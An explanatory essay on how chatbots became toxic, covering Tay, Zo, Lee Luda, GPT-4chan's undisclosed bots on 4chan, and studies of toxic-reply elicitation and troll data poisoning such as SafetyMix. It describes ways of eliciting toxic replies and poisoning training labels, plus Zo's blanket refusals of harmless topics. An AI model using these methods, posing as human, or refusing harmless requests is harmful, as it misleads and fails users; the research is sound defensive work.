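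To show that Tay learned a reply from its users, you would need a phrase one user typed, the same phrase in a later reply to somebody else, and some reason to think it wasn't already in Tay's data. None of the published examples appears to meet all three conditions. BuzzFeed News states that Tay absorbed hate speech and began to produce it unprompted, but its main examples are from the repeat game and the photograph game. The BBC's *Tay* similarly attributes the chatbot's views to "nurture, not nature".

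A popular tweet set a friendly early post by Tay beside later Nazi ones and joked that the change had taken less than 24 hours. Two or three posts out of 96,000 can't show such a change. Even a real rise in offensive posts wouldn't prove that Tay had learned anything, because users might have dictated more of them. If a chatbot that never learns posted 6,000 tweets an hour, and users dictated no insults in the morning and 300 an hour in the evening, the offensive share of its posts would rise from zero to 5%. A proper test would send the same harmless messages from new accounts in the morning and in the evening and compare how often the replies were toxic, much as researchers later did with other chatbots in the laboratory.

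Users can poison a chatbot in a day or two. Thomas quotes a developer whose own chatbot turned racist that quickly. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic person. Months later the chatbot still occasionally made racist remarks, though fewer than before. The important difference from Tay is that someone with access to the logs found the cause and disclosed it.

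### What Microsoft told the public

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. In its first statement, which Snopes (2016) reproduces, Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". This suggests that learning was at least part of the problem. But on 24 March a spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The next day, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

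Lee admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that he did not say what it was. The repeat function is the obvious candidate and fits Lee's description well, but so would a weakness in how Tay learned.

Microsoft never published Tay's code, its training data, its conversation logs or a count of the offensive posts by cause. It also did not explain how, or how fast, one user's messages could affect Tay's replies to another. Without this information, the claim that Tay was "trained" into racism is unproven for all of the offensive posts. Training may have caused some of them, but it isn't needed to explain the ones that users dictated.

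### Was the abuse foreseeable?

Lee said in his team's defence that it had prepared for abuse by putting in a lot of filtering, studying how diverse groups of users got on with Tay, and stress-testing it under a variety of conditions. But he took full responsibility for not foreseeing this attack. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a careful company could have missed it.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that developers of learning software can't use ignorance as an excuse when it behaves harmfully. By learning software they mean any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays fixed after release, so its developers can usually trace an error to a piece of code and repair it. The developers of learning software can't fully know how it will behave once the public has changed it. They know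 this in advance, so the paper argues that they should expect harmful behaviour and guard against it before release.

They conclude from this that developers should control what the software learns from at first, test it for longer than other software, and be open about what they don't understand. They also want a board like those that approve university experiments on people to review any learning software that interacts with the public. They doubt that such a board would have approved Tay.

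They also think Microsoft should have had people monitoring Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive posts. Blocking every offensive post would have required somebody to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed about nine people at a time, and more at busy hours. It could have afforded this, although replies would have been slower.

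The weak point is the assumption that learning caused the failure. If most of the worst posts came from the repeat function, Tay did what its developers had programmed it to do, and the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with the failure. This makes Microsoft's position worse, because anyone could predict, without knowing about machine learning, that strangers would use a program that posts whatever they dictate to post insults. Thomas therefore blames ordinary quality control, which should have found and removed the function.

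Other chatbots had also turned offensive before Tay. SimSimi had been in trouble for four years by then. NDTV lists several more, including one from Anthony Garvan's 2014 game *Bot or Not?*, in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a machine. That chatbot learned from its earlier conversations and turned offensive after the game became popular on Reddit. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft should have known better because the established state of the art was higher. She credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake, and contrasted it with a researcher who denied responsibility for his own Twitter bots.

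### The users' part

Neff and Nagy studied how users saw Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and sorted them by theme. Some people saw Tay as a victim, an innocent program exposed to the worst of humanity. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the killer machines in science fiction.

Gina Neff and Peter Nagy conclude that Tay's behaviour came from its design and its users together, an idea they call "symbiotic agency". In their account, Microsoft made a program that invited people to play with it, and what people did depended on what they imagined a chatbot to be. Microsoft pictured young people chatting about music, while the trolls saw a program they could get to say terrible things.

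This description seems right, and the repeat function is an almost perfect example because users supplied the words for a function the developers had built. But Neff and Nagy say they did not set out to explain how and why Tay became antisocial. The 1,000 tweets they studied are evidence of how people talked about Tay, and can't establish whether it learned from its users.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that everybody who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it posted, but only Microsoft has to account for what happened and for what the company does next. They also examined news coverage of the case and found it generally simplistic and inclined to favour business interests. Blaming the internet for corrupting Tay suits Microsoft better than saying the company released a chatbot that posted anything users dictated.

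### XiaoIce in China

Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce made Tay's failure look more surprising. Published figures from 2016 put XiaoIce's users at between 15 million and 40 million, mainly on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. Many confided in it when they were lonely or had lost a job. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft's similar chatbots in China and Japan had never caused anything like the trouble with Tay. Some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot, according to a Santa Clara University comparison of the two.

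The difference could have several causes. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, and a troll gets less out of an offensive reply that few people see. They also mention Twitter's established culture of harassment and pranks. Filtering is another possible cause. In November 2016 Microsoft confirmed that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" in XiaoIce but did not name the topics (Fortune, 2016). Chinese authorities censor political content, so a company there has a strong reason to filter heavily from the start.

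Neff and Nagy describe Tay's and XiaoIce's code as functionally similar, but XiaoIce may have lacked a repeat function that strangers could use in public, which alone could explain much of the contrast. XiaoIce had also been running for almost two years when Tay was released, which gave its developers time to correct mistakes. The comparison can't separate these causes or show that Chinese users were kinder.

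In August 2017, the internet company Tencent removed XiaoIce, known there as XiaoBing, and another company's chatbot, BabyQ, from its chat app. Fortune (2017) reports that XiaoBing had told a user that its "China dream is to go to America", and that BabyQ had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. These replies were unacceptable because of where the chatbots operated, although neither insulted anybody or expressed prejudice against a group. A chatbot's good record therefore depends partly on what local people consider a bad reply.

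### Zo and blocking by keyword

Immediately after Tay's failure, the technology commentator Azeem Azhar suggested that Microsoft should have made it refuse to respond to certain words, such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", or answer them with a stock reply. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, released in December 2016, behaved much like that. Zo would not discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether the user's remark was hostile, friendly or neutral. According to The Hustle's *Why, though?*, it wouldn't talk about the Middle East even with a user who said they lived there.

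A list of blocked words is quick and easy to set up, and it stops some of the easiest attempts to provoke a chatbot. But it also blocks harmless messages. A user who types "My grandmother in the Middle East taught me to cook" gets the same refusal as someone who types an insult about the region. The list also misses hostile messages that avoid the listed words, and if it checks only the user's messages, it can't stop the chatbot from bringing up a subject itself. In July 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was "very violent" during a conversation about healthcare. Reports of Zo refusing to discuss the Qur'an came a year later, so Microsoft may have added the word in response.

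The list also introduced a bias. Zo would talk about Christianity but refused to talk about the holy books of Islam and Judaism. No single refusal stated a prejudiced opinion, but a Muslim or Jewish user who mentioned religion would find that the chatbot treated the subject as shameful, and a Christian user would not. In 2018, the news site Quartz judged Zo to be even worse than Tay. This seems exaggerated, given what Tay posted, though Zo's refusals could affect people who had done nothing to provoke them.

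*Let's Talk About Race*, a 2018 paper by Ari Schlesinger, Kenton O'Hara and Alex Taylor, criticizes blacklists more broadly for treating race as a subject to avoid. People have many ordinary reasons to talk about race, and for some it is part of describing their own lives. The paper traces chatbots' difficulty with the subject to biased databases, language processing that concentrates on the form of sentences, and deep learning systems whose workings are hard to inspect. Blocking words changes none of these. The abusive sentences stay in the data, and the program still can't tell a racist remark from a complaint about one.

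## Toxicity learned from records of human conversation, 2017 to 2022

A chatbot can become abusive without any trolls, because people often abuse each other in the conversations that its developers train it on. In 2017, *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* found offensive material in many shared datasets, and developers later used much larger ones. Reddit, where people discuss posts in threads of comments, was especially convenient because a comment and its reply make a ready-made context-response pair. Microsoft trained a chatbot called DialoGPT on 147 million Reddit threads, and Facebook trained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion. If Reddit users tend to answer an insult with another insult, or with approval, a model trained on their replies will tend to do the same.

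### Agreeing with insults

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 and used DialoGPT and GPT-3, a large general language model from OpenAI, to write another comment for each. Five paid workers per thread then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the comments before it. Half of the threads were chosen at random. The other half ended in a comment that a classifier had flagged as offensive, because a random sample alone would have contained few such comments.

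Reddit users expressed agreement in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to harmless ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. The workers rated about 91% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive too.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it, so the 42% may overstate how many of Reddit's readers approve of insults. Suppose 100 people read an insult and 10 of them approve. If 5 of those 10 reply, and only 7 of the other 90 do, then 5 of the 12 replies, or 42%, agree with the insult. Developers would train a chatbot on those 12 replies, with no record of the 88 readers who stayed silent. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it would apply to any forum where people choose what to answer.

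The percentages are fairly rough, because a reply counted as agreeing if two of the five workers thought so, and the workers often disagreed. The comparison between offensive and harmless comments is more reliable, and an automated analysis of five million threads supports it. In that analysis, Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with harmless ones.

### What filtering and polite conversations changed

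DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases before training it, which greatly reduced its use of profanity. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained a word or phrase from a list of profanities, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and 66% for Reddit users. But 179 of its 2,000 replies were still offensive. GPT-3 produced 389, though the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the filter. A filter like this can leave a chatbot that insults people without using profanity, which is harder to detect automatically.

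BlenderBot's developers tried something else. After training it on Reddit, they fine-tuned it on about 5,000 polite conversations between paid workers. Baheti and colleagues compared it with DialoGPT on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and had people judge the replies:

| Chatbot | Offensive replies | Replies agreeing with the offensive comment | Plausible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
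| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 65.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 91.2% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 77.2% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive and agreed most often. It often began its replies with "I know right?", which is friendly in most conversations but endorses a sexist remark when said in reply to one. It had apparently learned to be supportive from polite conversations that included too few examples of when not to be. Some of the difference in agreement may be due to fluency, because a third of DialoGPT's replies made little sense, and incoherent replies rarely express agreement.

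The last row of the table shows Baheti and colleagues' best result. They used classifiers to select Reddit replies that were inoffensive and took no side, then fine-tuned DialoGPT on them. When they selected only for inoffensiveness, offensiveness fell but agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4% on an automated measure. A filter that scores each reply without its context can't detect agreement with an insult.

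### Lee Luda and private messages

The makers of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot for everyday chat, built its store of replies from private messages on the messaging app KakaoTalk. They launched it in December 2020 and suspended it in January 2021, after users subjected it to sexual abuse and it made prejudiced remarks about minorities. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) attributes the suspension to hateful speech and sexual discrimination. The use of the messages also led to a privacy ruling, and the makers later rebuilt the chatbot.

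Users' abuse of Lee Luda and the chatbot's remarks about minorities are separate problems. An obscene message from a user is evidence about that user, not about what the chatbot had learned. If Lee Luda answered in kind, the user had at least provoked the reply. Users may also have raised the subject of minorities, perhaps hoping for a bad answer, but the prejudiced remarks came from stored messages that other people had written to a friend or partner.

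The two can be hard to separate, because a harmless stored sentence can become a biased reply, as may have happened with Tay's answer about the Holocaust. The best evidence of prejudice in the data is a neutral question followed by an answer that is prejudiced by itself. A screenshot that begins with a leading question is much weaker evidence.

A chatbot that reuses private messages can also reveal somebody's name or address to a stranger. A toxicity classifier would not block such a reply if it was polite.

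### Harmless questions that drew toxic replies

Si and colleagues studied how often chatbots give toxic replies to non-toxic messages. They began with two public chatbots that had first been trained on Reddit. One was the smallest version of BlenderBot, and the other was TwitterBot, a larger model that its developers had then fine-tuned on Twitter conversations. Si and colleagues sent both chatbots a million posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism, and comments from four Reddit forums. They scored every post and reply with Google's Perspective API and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

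Toxic /pol/ posts made toxic replies more likely. The small BlenderBot gave a toxic reply to about 11% of the toxic posts and 7% of the harmless ones, and for TwitterBot the figures were about 15% and 4%. Most of BlenderBot's toxic replies still followed harmless posts, because harmless posts were far more common. Of all its exchanges, 5.21% were a harmless post followed by a toxic reply, and 3.17% were a toxic post followed by a toxic reply. With comments from the Reddit forums, only 0.45% to 1.46% of exchanges were a harmless comment followed by a toxic reply.

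The harmless posts that drew toxic replies were often questions, and often about race, gender or politics. A plausible reason is that Reddit threads on these subjects turn nasty more often than threads about cooking, so a neutral question about them resembles the start of many recorded quarrels.

However, "harmless" here means only that Perspective gave the post a low score, and Perspective misses many prejudiced opinions expressed in polite language. Some of the posts, for example, were loaded questions about Jews, which most users would never type.

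Si and colleagues then looked for a quicker way to find such inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the harmless posts that had drawn toxic replies from each chatbot, then used it to generate 3,000 similar queries per chatbot. For TwitterBot, 23.47% of the queries were harmless and drew a toxic reply, compared with 2.68% of the original posts. The method failed on the small BlenderBot, where the rate fell from 5.21% to 2.70%. Si and colleagues think this chatbot may be so sensitive to wording that small changes to a post stop it from drawing a toxic reply.

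An attacker may not be able to send a million posts to the chatbot he wants to provoke. Si and colleagues therefore tried the TwitterBot queries on three chatbots that had played no part in building them. For comparison, they also sent messages from a collection of polite conversations. The table gives the share of all inputs that were harmless and drew a toxic reply:

| Chatbot | Polite messages | Generated queries | Best refined queries |
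|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, medium | 0.71% | 3.27% | 4.03% |
| BlenderBot, large | 0.71% | 6.67% | 10.57% |
| DialoGPT | 0.00% | 8.27% | 10.70% |

DialoGPT and the medium BlenderBot are about the same size, but DialoGPT gave toxic replies more than twice as often. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to BlenderBot's cleaner fine-tuning data. This explanation fits the results of Baheti and colleagues, although DialoGPT and BlenderBot also differ in design.

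The exact rates depend heavily on the classifier. On 950 sentences that three of the researchers labelled by hand, Perspective had a precision of 53% and a recall of 64%. Correcting for its false alarms and misses would lower DialoGPT's 8.27% to about 7%, but a second classifier, designed for dialogue, rated only 3.70% of the model's replies unsafe. Both classifiers found far fewer bad replies to polite messages than to the generated queries, so the queries almost certainly worked, though it is uncertain how well.

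These experiments elicited toxic replies without changing the chatbots' weights, but poisoning experiments need such figures as a baseline. Suppose a poisoned DialoGPT gives toxic replies to 10% of its inputs. If the inputs are polite messages, the poisoning explains nearly all of the 10%, since the clean model's rate was zero. If they are the generated queries, the clean model's rate was already 8.27%, so the poisoning added less than two percentage points. The baseline also has to come from the same chatbot and classifier.

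Si and colleagues also tested some defences. A safety filter that replaced unsafe messages cut the rate for generated queries to 0.80% on the large BlenderBot and 2.93% on DialoGPT, but users then got no proper answer to some harmless questions. They also tested a version of the large BlenderBot fine-tuned on conversations in which people respond well to being told they have said something offensive. Its rate was 2.77%, down from 6.67%, and it could still answer those questions.

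### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, deliberately trained a model on hateful posts. He fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on 134.5 million /pol/ posts from 2016 to 2019. *Automated Trolling* identifies the source as a published research dataset, the one Si and colleagues had used for their 4chan inputs. Kilcher called the model GPT-4chan and announced it in a video on 3 June.

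Kilcher chose the data himself, so nobody poisoned his model. But training works the same way whoever picks the data, and GPT-4chan shows what happens when nearly all of the fine-tuning data comes from a hateful forum. It can't show how small a share would be enough to make a model toxic. GPT-J also had no safety training to overcome, unlike the assistants that researchers later fine-tuned on toxic text.

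Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, reports that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. Kilcher estimated that they wrote more than 10% of the board's posts on one of those days, a figure repeated in Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*.

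Users noticed the flood and argued about whether it came from a government agent, a team or a bot. Blank posts gave the bots away. People on 4chan often post a picture with no text, and such posts are blank in a text dataset. The model had learned to write blank posts from this data, but the bots couldn't attach pictures, so their posts were empty. Even after Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

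The posts on /pol/ are poor evidence of how much the training changed the model, because the bots were replying to hateful threads. A small test with harmless inputs is more informative. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, KCramer describes entering four harmless tweets in the model's public demo. Three produced offensive text. The model answered one with a racial slur and turned another, a sentence about climate change, into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. KCramer guessed from this that about 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but four attempts are weak evidence for that estimate.

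The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum with many teenage users. She said no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment.

Kilcher called the project a prank. According to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, he argued that users of /pol/ expect bots and bad language and that the experiment had affected them very little. This is plausible for regular users, though nobody appears to have checked. It does not justify letting anyone download the model, since they could use it elsewhere on people who did not expect bots or bad language.

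Kilcher asked his critics for one concrete case of harm that would have been impossible with existing models or a list of swear words, and pointed out that he had not released the code for the bots. The Gradient replied that he had still done several of the steps for anyone who wanted to build one, and compared his request to releasing malware and demanding proof of damage a few days later. The critics have the stronger argument. Somebody could have trained a similar model from the same public materials, but the project took Kilcher about three months, while downloading his model takes minutes.

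His most surprising claim was that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. All three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, though, because language models pick up the misconceptions from people's writing. The Gradient suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-4chan forget some of them and answer more randomly, and that training on random strings of characters would raise the score further. In the part with written answers, true but irrelevant replies count as truthful, so a model can score well without answering the question. The higher score is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the test than of 4chan making the model more truthful.

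Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, disapproved of the experiment but at first kept the model on the site for research, with the demo switched off. After protests, the company restricted access to the model and soon removed it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere. In *Conditions for availability*, another discussion on the site, a participant wrote that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release and that the company should have asked him to wait.

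The group frzr-labs has since rebuilt the model on a newer base. Its page for the new version, *Yotsuba*, limits access to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose identity it can verify. Kilcher could have done much the same in 2022 by asking people to email him for the model, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations.

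## Learning from users after release, 2019 to 2022

Tay had shown developers the danger of training a chatbot on what the public typed, but researchers at Facebook returned to the idea within three years, mainly because of cost. Developers were paying people to write sample conversations, and paid writers don't talk about the same things as people who chat because they want to. A released chatbot has far more conversations than developers could pay for, on subjects its users care about.

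The researchers used dialog-based learning and retrained their chatbots in batches rather than after every message. Retraining in batches gives developers time to look for bad text before the chatbot learns from it, but it doesn't stop trolls from poisoning the chatbot. Jason Weston of Facebook co-wrote all five of the main studies from this period, so they share many methods and assumptions.

### The self-feeding chatbot

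Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, describe a "self-feeding" chatbot, which collects its own training examples. It was a retrieval-based chatbot that chose among 127,712 replies from conversations between paid workers. It learned in four steps:

1. Estimate the user's satisfaction. After each message, a separate model gives the conversation a score between 0 and 1. It relies largely on the user's latest words, because people often complain when a reply makes no sense.
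2. Keep good exchanges. If the score is above 0.5, the program saves a new context-response pair, with the conversation so far as the context and the user's message as the response.
3. Ask for feedback after bad ones. If the score is below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks "What should I have said instead?" The program saves the answer together with the conversation as it stood before the bad reply.
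4. Retrain. At intervals, the developers train the chatbot again on the original conversations and everything it has saved.

Suppose a user types "I've just come back from Kansas" and the chatbot answers "I love pizza". The user replies "What are you talking about?", which gets a low score, so the chatbot asks what it should have said. The user types "You could have asked me how it was", and the program saves this as the feedback for "I've just come back from Kansas". About half of the users' answers, like this one, could not have served as replies word for word, but the chatbot still improved by learning to predict them.

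Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot on its own replies, which made it worse even when they used only replies that seemed to have satisfied the user.

Researchers measured the gain by giving the chatbot a conversation and 20 possible replies, one of which a person had given. Random guessing would pick that reply 5% of the time. A chatbot trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people picked it 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 saved exchanges and 60,000 answers to the feedback question raised this to 39.7%. When the chatbot started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised it only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Learning from users therefore helps most when a developer has little other data.

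The users in this experiment were paid workers told to chat naturally, so they had little reason to troll. Hancock and colleagues did not filter what the workers typed. In a public release, the satisfaction score would probably offer little protection, because it measures whether the user seems happy, not whether the message is decent. A troll who cheerfully types a racist joke may seem very satisfied, and the program would save the joke as a good response. If the troll pretended to be annoyed, the program would ask for a better reply, and the troll could supply an offensive one.

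The damage would have been limited in this chatbot because it could send only replies from its original store. A troll could influence which reply it picked but couldn't add an insult to the store. A generative chatbot that learned in the same way could write insults itself.

### Learning from players of a game

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put a chatbot into a free online game that was open to the public and set in a medieval fantasy world. The player and the chatbot each played a character, such as a thief, and each sent six messages. By the time the researchers stopped to analyse the results, 13,188 people had played.

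The first version of the chatbot had learned only from conversations between paid workers. The researchers retrained it on 50,982 examples from the game, released the new version, and then added another 180,010 examples to train a third. Accuracy on conversations from the game, again with 20 possible replies, rose from 81.61% to 84.60% and then to 87.63%. The researchers paid only for advertising, which cost about a fifth as much as paid workers' messages.

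The researchers took several precautions against abuse. They used only retrieval-based chatbots in the game, so they could check every possible reply for offensive language beforehand. A toxicity classifier labeled messages from both sides of each conversation as safe or unsafe. The fictional setting also helped, since a thief's threat to rob another character is much less offensive than the same threat from a digital assistant to its user. Players used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as the paid workers had, which is reasonable in a game with daggers but would be alarming in a chatbot for everyday conversation.

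The game also awarded players stars for good acting, based on a model's rating of how well each message fitted the character and the conversation. Shuster and colleagues used these scores to test whether they should discard the worst data. Surprisingly, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%, when they dropped the lowest-scoring conversations, and fell further when they dropped more.

Trolls could still do harm. A player could get a low acting score just by being bored and typing "ok" six times, and the safety classifier had already checked the messages. The test also measured whether the chatbot picked the reply a person had given, not whether its replies were toxic.

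### BlenderBot 3 and its users

In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The large generative chatbot could search the web and keep notes on a conversation. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022) planned to retrain it in large batches on conversations that users had agreed to share. Users could also mark a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down and give a reason.

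Because BlenderBot 3 composed its own replies, nobody could check them all in advance. The system used a safety classifier and a list of suspicious words to screen the user's messages and each reply before the user saw it. If either detected a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. Meta AI (2022) also required users to agree not to provoke offensive statements deliberately, but this rule would do little to stop people who intended to.

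*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days of its release, BlenderBot 3 had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Joelle Pineau, who headed fundamental AI research at Meta, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public trials as necessary. Fortune (2022) quotes her as saying that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations to use in improving the chatbot.

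Users could not have poisoned BlenderBot 3's weights in those few days, because Meta had not yet retrained it on their conversations. The replies probably came from its original training data, from web pages it had looked up, or from what the user had just typed.

Users' messages were a danger to later versions of the chatbot. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that paid workers judged 31% of the human messages in a BlenderBot 3 sample to be poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all the human messages in the sample (0.31 × 0.42). Most of the other poor messages were off topic or made no sense.

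Shuster and colleagues found that users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. A developer could therefore judge a message partly by the user's other messages.

This can help because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, and an honest user sends ten. The classifier has a 65% chance of flagging at least one of them, so a single flag is weak evidence that a user is a troll. It has only about a 1.3% chance of flagging four or more, so that many flags are fairly strong evidence.

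### The SafetyMix test

Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of learning from a mixture of trolls and honest users, called helpers. Each simulated user supplies messages and labels them safe or unsafe, and a safety classifier learns from the labels. A troll who labels insults as safe can teach the classifier to let insults through.

The messages came from a collection of 30,000 that paid workers had written for earlier research. Half were ordinary, and the workers had written the other half to be difficult for a classifier, for example by being abusive without swear words. For each run, Ju and colleagues took 200 messages for training and 24 for deciding when to stop training, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and changed some of the trolls' labels. They then trained a classifier with 128 million parameters, already trained on a large amount of other text,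 and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

Only 100 of the test messages were unsafe, so a classifier that called everything safe would be right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore reported balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and the unsafe messages. By that measure, the same classifier would have an error rate of 50%.

With only helpers, the error rate was 4%. It rose to 31% when half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. About 40% of individual examples were therefore poisoned, which is a very high rate. The experiment tested a large group of trolls on a classifier with little training data, so its results can't be used to predict how a few trolls would affect one trained on millions of examples.

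Ju and colleagues gave the defences no information about which users were trolls. The defences used cross-validation to look for suspicious labels. They divided the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out, repeating this until every example had a prediction. A user's label was suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. These models also learned from trolls, but they can still be useful as long as most of the labels are right.

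Removing every suspicious example reduced the error rate from 31% to 19%. Removing all the data from users with too many suspicious examples reduced it only to 23%, partly because trolls also label some messages correctly. The best method first removed all data from the most suspicious users and then removed suspicious examples from everyone else, which cut the error rate to 12%. Even with perfect knowledge of the trolls' bad examples, the error rate would have been 8%, because removing them leaves less data to learn from.

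The best method removed 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. A developer with plenty of data could accept the loss of good data more easily than one with 200 messages.

### Mixing a message's score with its author's

Banning a user completely is a crude solution, so Ju and colleagues also tried giving each example a score that takes its author into account:

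$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x)\setminus x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is example *x*'s own trust score, and *g* is the average trust score of everything else the same user submitted. The number α sets the weight of *f*(*x*) relative to *g*, so at α = 1 the user's other submissions have no effect. The program removes examples whose combined score falls below a chosen threshold.

The trust score measures how well the user's label agrees with the model's prediction:

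$$f(x) = y\,p + (1-y)(1-p)$$

The label *y* is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if safe, and *p* is the model's estimated probability that the message is unsafe.

Suppose a helper marks "I could murder a pizza" as safe. Because of the word "murder", the model wrongly assigns a 0.7 probability that the message is unsafe, so the label's trust score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The helper's other labels have an average trust score of 0.8. With α at 0.5, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

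A troll marks a real insult as safe. The model again estimates 0.7, so this example also has a trust score of 0.3. But the troll's other labels average 0.3, which gives a combined score of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps the helper's example and removes the troll's. Without the scores from each user's other labels, it would have removed both.

With this formula, the program can also keep messages that the troll labels correctly. If one of these gets a trust score of 0.9, its combined score is about 0.6, so it stays in.

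The table compares the classifier's error rates using this mixed score and the two kinds of removal, for all the trolls in SafetyMix. Half of the users were trolls in every row.

| Type of troll | No defence | Remove suspicious examples | Remove suspicious users, then examples | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| Master troll: does the same with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 14% |
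| Safe troll: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Unsafe troll: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| Lazy troll: labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Gaslight troll: sends only disguised abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 30% |

Removing both users and examples worked at least as well as the other two methods against every type of troll. The mixed score was less consistent and barely helped against trolls who marked everything unsafe. But against gaslight trolls, all three defences made the classifier worse.

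### Trolls who send only disguised abuse

A gaslight troll sends only abuse phrased in inoffensive words, and falsely labels everything "safe". Ju and colleagues think these trolls are difficult partly because the training data contains no messages of this kind with the right label. The checking model was therefore trained on a great deal of disguised abuse marked safe and none marked unsafe.

Suppose this model estimates only a 0.2 probability that a troll's message is unsafe. The troll has marked it safe, so its trust score is 0.8. His other messages look just as innocent and get the same score, so his average and the combined score are also 0.8. His record, which was supposed to expose him, therefore makes him look reliable.

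A helper may score lower than the troll. Suppose she correctly marks a nasty message as unsafe, but the model has learned to classify too many messages as safe and gives only a 0.3 probability that this one is unsafe. Her label then gets a trust score of 0.3. Even if her other labels average 0.8, her combined score is 0.55, well below the troll's, so any threshold high enough to remove his messages would also remove hers.

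The published figures fit this explanation for two of the methods. Filtering by the mixed score caught only 7% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and only 22% of the examples it removed came from those trolls. About half of all the examples came from trolls, so removing examples at random would have been more accurate. Removing suspicious examples without considering the author was also less accurate than random removal, with 29% of its removals correct.

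The method that removed whole users had the highest error rate, 38%, even though it removed 63% of the trolls' examples and nothing from other users. Ju and colleagues don't explain this. Part of the reason may be that the trolls' labels could also affect the 24 messages used to decide when to stop training. The three methods that considered authors had error rates of 28% to 38%, compared with 21% for no defence. The only defence that didn't increase the error rate adjusted the labels gradually during training, and it also ended at 21%.

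Real trolls could behave like this without a sophisticated plan. People who chat with a bot usually don't label their own messages, so a developer who trains on everything they type in effect marks it all as acceptable. The simulated trolls are unusual in that they send only disguised abuse, whereas a real troll who also types obvious insults leaves evidence that a classifier can find.

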